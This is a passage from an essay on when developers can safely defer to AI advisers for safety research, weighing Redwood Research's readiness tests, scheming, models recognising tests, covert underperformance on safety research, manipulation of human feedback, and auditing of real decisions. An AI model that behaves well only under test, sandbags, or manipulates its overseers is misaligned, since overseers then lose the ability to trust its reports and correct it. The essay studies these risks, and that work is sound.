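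A bounded overseer also may not follow its planned deference weight in every case. Suppose it plans to move to 0.80 whenever the adviser reports 0.90, but one such report describes a way of stealing passwords that the overseer had never considered, and the overseer moves to 0.95. According to the essay, it isn't inherently irrational for the overseer to be surprised by its own response in this way. The plan only requires that its final credences average 0.80 across all reports of 0.90, so a developer shouldn't count a single departure as incoherence.

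A system that learns from human feedback would be dangerous if it fully endorsed its future beliefs, because it would accept whatever beliefs the feedback gave it, even if it had manipulated people into giving that feedback. The essay proposes that the system endorse future beliefs only to the extent that they come from legitimate reasoning. Signs of legitimate reasoning include valid logic, credible assumptions, resistance to Dutch books, no motive to reach a particular conclusion, and having survived attempts at refutation.

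When an overseer can't check an adviser's conclusion, it could use such a list to judge the argument. But the list has dozens of entries and no weights, so the overseer can't use it to decide whether to move to 0.60 or 0.80. The essay also warns that a system trained to produce whatever people would endorse, much as an evaluation simulator does, would probably exploit mistakes in how people decide what to endorse.

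### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

An overseer most needs an adviser on questions whose answers it can't check, so it has no record of the adviser's accuracy on them. The adviser's success on similar questions may not carry over. Konrad and colleagues describe a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex management task, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than those who didn't.

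This matters most for a proposal to hand AI safety research over to AI systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AI systems do almost all the work of building safer and more capable successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests several ways to test whether a system is ready:

- **Held-out discoveries.** Developers remove a body of research from the training data and see whether the system makes similar progress. They could use an established field such as string theory, where experts can judge the results, or unpublished work on AI safety.
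- **Forecasts.** Developers never train the system to forecast, then ask it to predict events as well as it can. Good forecasting draws on some of the same judgement as good strategy, and events eventually show who was right.
- **Human scoring.** Experts grade the system's work on smaller conceptual problems, or compare its answers with those of people.
- **Trial runs.** The system works alone on a long project. At 50 times human speed, one month would produce about four years' worth of work.

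Another proposal holds that handing a task from people to AI systems makes it safer if the systems are more capable than those people in every relevant way and at least as trustworthy. To test capability, developers could remove a year of AI safety research from the training data and ask the system to rediscover it. To establish trust, they would argue that the system will probably behave safely in the real task if it behaves safely in similar tests and isn't pretending to be safe.

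No test can closely resemble years of independent research, so this proposal relies on small steps. A system that people have tested on short tasks tests its successor on slightly longer ones, and so on. Errors could build up along the way. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of preserving safety, ten steps would have only a 60 per cent chance. According to the proposal, a sufficiently safe system would notice and repair small errors before passing them on. Redwood Research hopes for something similar, but neither proposal has evidence that this would happen.

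The tests also cover less than they seem to. Held-out discoveries are ones that people eventually recognised as right, so testing on them leaves out questions on which people may never agree. Forecasts leave out questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether delaying a release would have prevented an accident. A trial run produces four years of work that someone has to check. Redwood Research thinks this is the main difficulty, because checking conceptual work can take nearly as long as doing it.

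Human scoring is the weakest of these tests. In philosophy or strategy, spending more effort doesn't reliably produce a correct answer to grade against. Suppose a panel of experts is right 70 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. An adviser that perfectly imitates the panel agrees with it every time. A better adviser, right 90 per cent of the time and with errors independent of the panel's, agrees with it only

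0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent

of the time. The panel would prefer the imitator. Critics of the small-steps proposal raise the same objection more generally, asking how people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could train a system to produce good ones.

Redwood Research suggests testing for this by deliberately weakening the oversight in training, then grading the result with better oversight. In the example, graders who are right 95 per cent of the time would agree with the imitator in 68 per cent of cases and with the better adviser in 86 per cent. The developer could repeat the test at several levels of difficulty to see whether performance falls as the questions become harder for the training panel to judge. Applying the result to questions that nobody can grade still means extrapolating the trend.

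Choosing which research to automate first can also reduce the risk. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* expresses the most optimism about research that experiments or formal methods can check. It proposes automating that research first, then using the results to help automate conceptual research.

Redwood Research also recommends deferring to systems that are only slightly more capable than the work requires. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be *scheming* (pretending to share their developers' goals while pursuing their own). They could still work quickly, since a system as capable as a top human expert might run more than 30 times faster. They could also decide later whether to defer to a more capable system, and would have more time to think about it than people do.

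This is good advice if the minimum is low enough. But Redwood Research admits that the work might require learning from limited data as efficiently as top experts do. A system with that ability could train on far more data than any person and quickly surpass people at most things. The minimum is also hard to locate because the skills that matter most, such as good strategic judgement, are the hardest to test.

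### An adviser that recognises the test

All these tests assume that the adviser behaves the same way in tests as in real decisions. Redwood Research says it leaves scheming, and systems recognising when they are being tested, to be solved separately. The small-steps proposal likewise requires that the system isn't faking. The proposals therefore describe what to do after developers have solved a problem that behaviour alone may not reveal.

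Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, tried to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Its score means that, given one of each, it would correctly identify which was which 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. They also cite research showing that developers can train or prompt models to do badly on selected tests deliberately. Redwood Research finds it concerning that Astra, an OpenAI model, covertly underperformed on safety research, although Redwood thinks an ambitious motive is unlikely.

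An adviser's ability to recognise tests affects each proposal differently. The adviser can't fake a held-out discovery if the developer has really removed the answer from its training data, so a pass is good evidence of ability. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the adviser may be hiding what it can do. Forecasts are similar, since an adviser can't fake accuracy about events that haven't happened yet. But neither test shows that the adviser will later use its ability on the developer's behalf. It could forecast accurately for a year and then mislead the developer about the one decision the adviser cares about.

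Human scoring gives even less protection, because an adviser that knows it is being graded can write what the graders want to read. Keeping the adviser near the minimum capability the work requires reduces the chance of scheming. But if the adviser hides its ability, the developer may conclude that it falls short and train a more capable system than necessary.

More tests help only if an untrustworthy adviser could recognise some of them and miss others. Suppose the developer is 90 per cent sure that an adviser is trustworthy. An untrustworthy one would recognise 80 per cent of tests and behave well in them, but would visibly misbehave in the rest. Passing one test raises the developer's confidence to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 92 per cent. If recognition is independent from test to test, passing ten raises it to 99 per cent. But if the adviser would recognise either all ten or none, because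 the same feature could give them all away, passing ten raises confidence only to 92 per cent.

As with coherence tests, training a model to pass a test for deception can make the test worthless, because the model may learn only to recognise the test. Reserving some tests for accepting or rejecting finished models is safer, although a developer who rejects enough models will eventually accept one that passes for the wrong reason.

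A better approach is to audit real decisions afterwards, because then there is no separate test for the adviser to detect. Auditing a random sample is effective against frequent misbehaviour, but it could easily miss an adviser that misbehaves only in rare, high-stakes decisions. Auditing every high-stakes decision would fix this, but only if someone can tell a bad decision from a good one before its effects become irreversible.

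### Why defer at all

Given these limits, a developer might prefer to keep people in charge of everything. Redwood Research argues that this will become increasingly uncompetitive and eventually infeasible. Suppose AI systems complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, the developer needs 500 people checking work eight hours a day. With fewer, people approve work they haven't read, and the developer ends up deferring to its AI systems without having decided to.

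People also make mistakes, leak secrets and tire of false alarms, so human oversight isn't automatically safer. Refusing to defer may delay work on defences while less careful developers carry on. Konrad and colleagues add that societies already rely on experts whose minds they can't inspect. Surgeons must pass exams, practise under supervision, and accept monitoring and legal liability, but nobody requires a theory of how they think. Konrad and colleagues argue that AI systems should likewise be permitted for specific uses, and that someone must be able to withdraw that permission.

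The comparison works well for code review, where the company can stop using an adviser that performs badly, but it is less convincing for safety research as a whole. Unlike a surgeon, an AI system can be copied thousands of times, and we know much less about how it behaves when nobody is watching. Withdrawing permission also works only if people can still notice a failure and act on it. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that a model can compromise their recommended checks by recognising tests or deliberately underperforming.

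Deference can be partial. Redwood Research describes handing over some tasks while people keep others, such as strategy, until later systems are good enough. It tentatively estimates that, after a good handover, the AI systems would have a more than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. But this is a guess, and it assumes that the first systems are already good enough to defer to.

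The decision to hand over also depends on how dangerous it is to keep people in charge. Suppose deferring has a 5 per cent chance of disaster if the adviser is trustworthy and 50 per cent if it isn't. If keeping people in charge has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the developer should defer only if it is at least 89 per cent sure that the adviser is trustworthy. If competition raises the risk of keeping people in charge to 30 per cent, the threshold falls to 44 per cent. The threshold falls even though the adviser is no more trustworthy, which is why Redwood Research would much rather developers gained more time for safety work than deferred in a rush.
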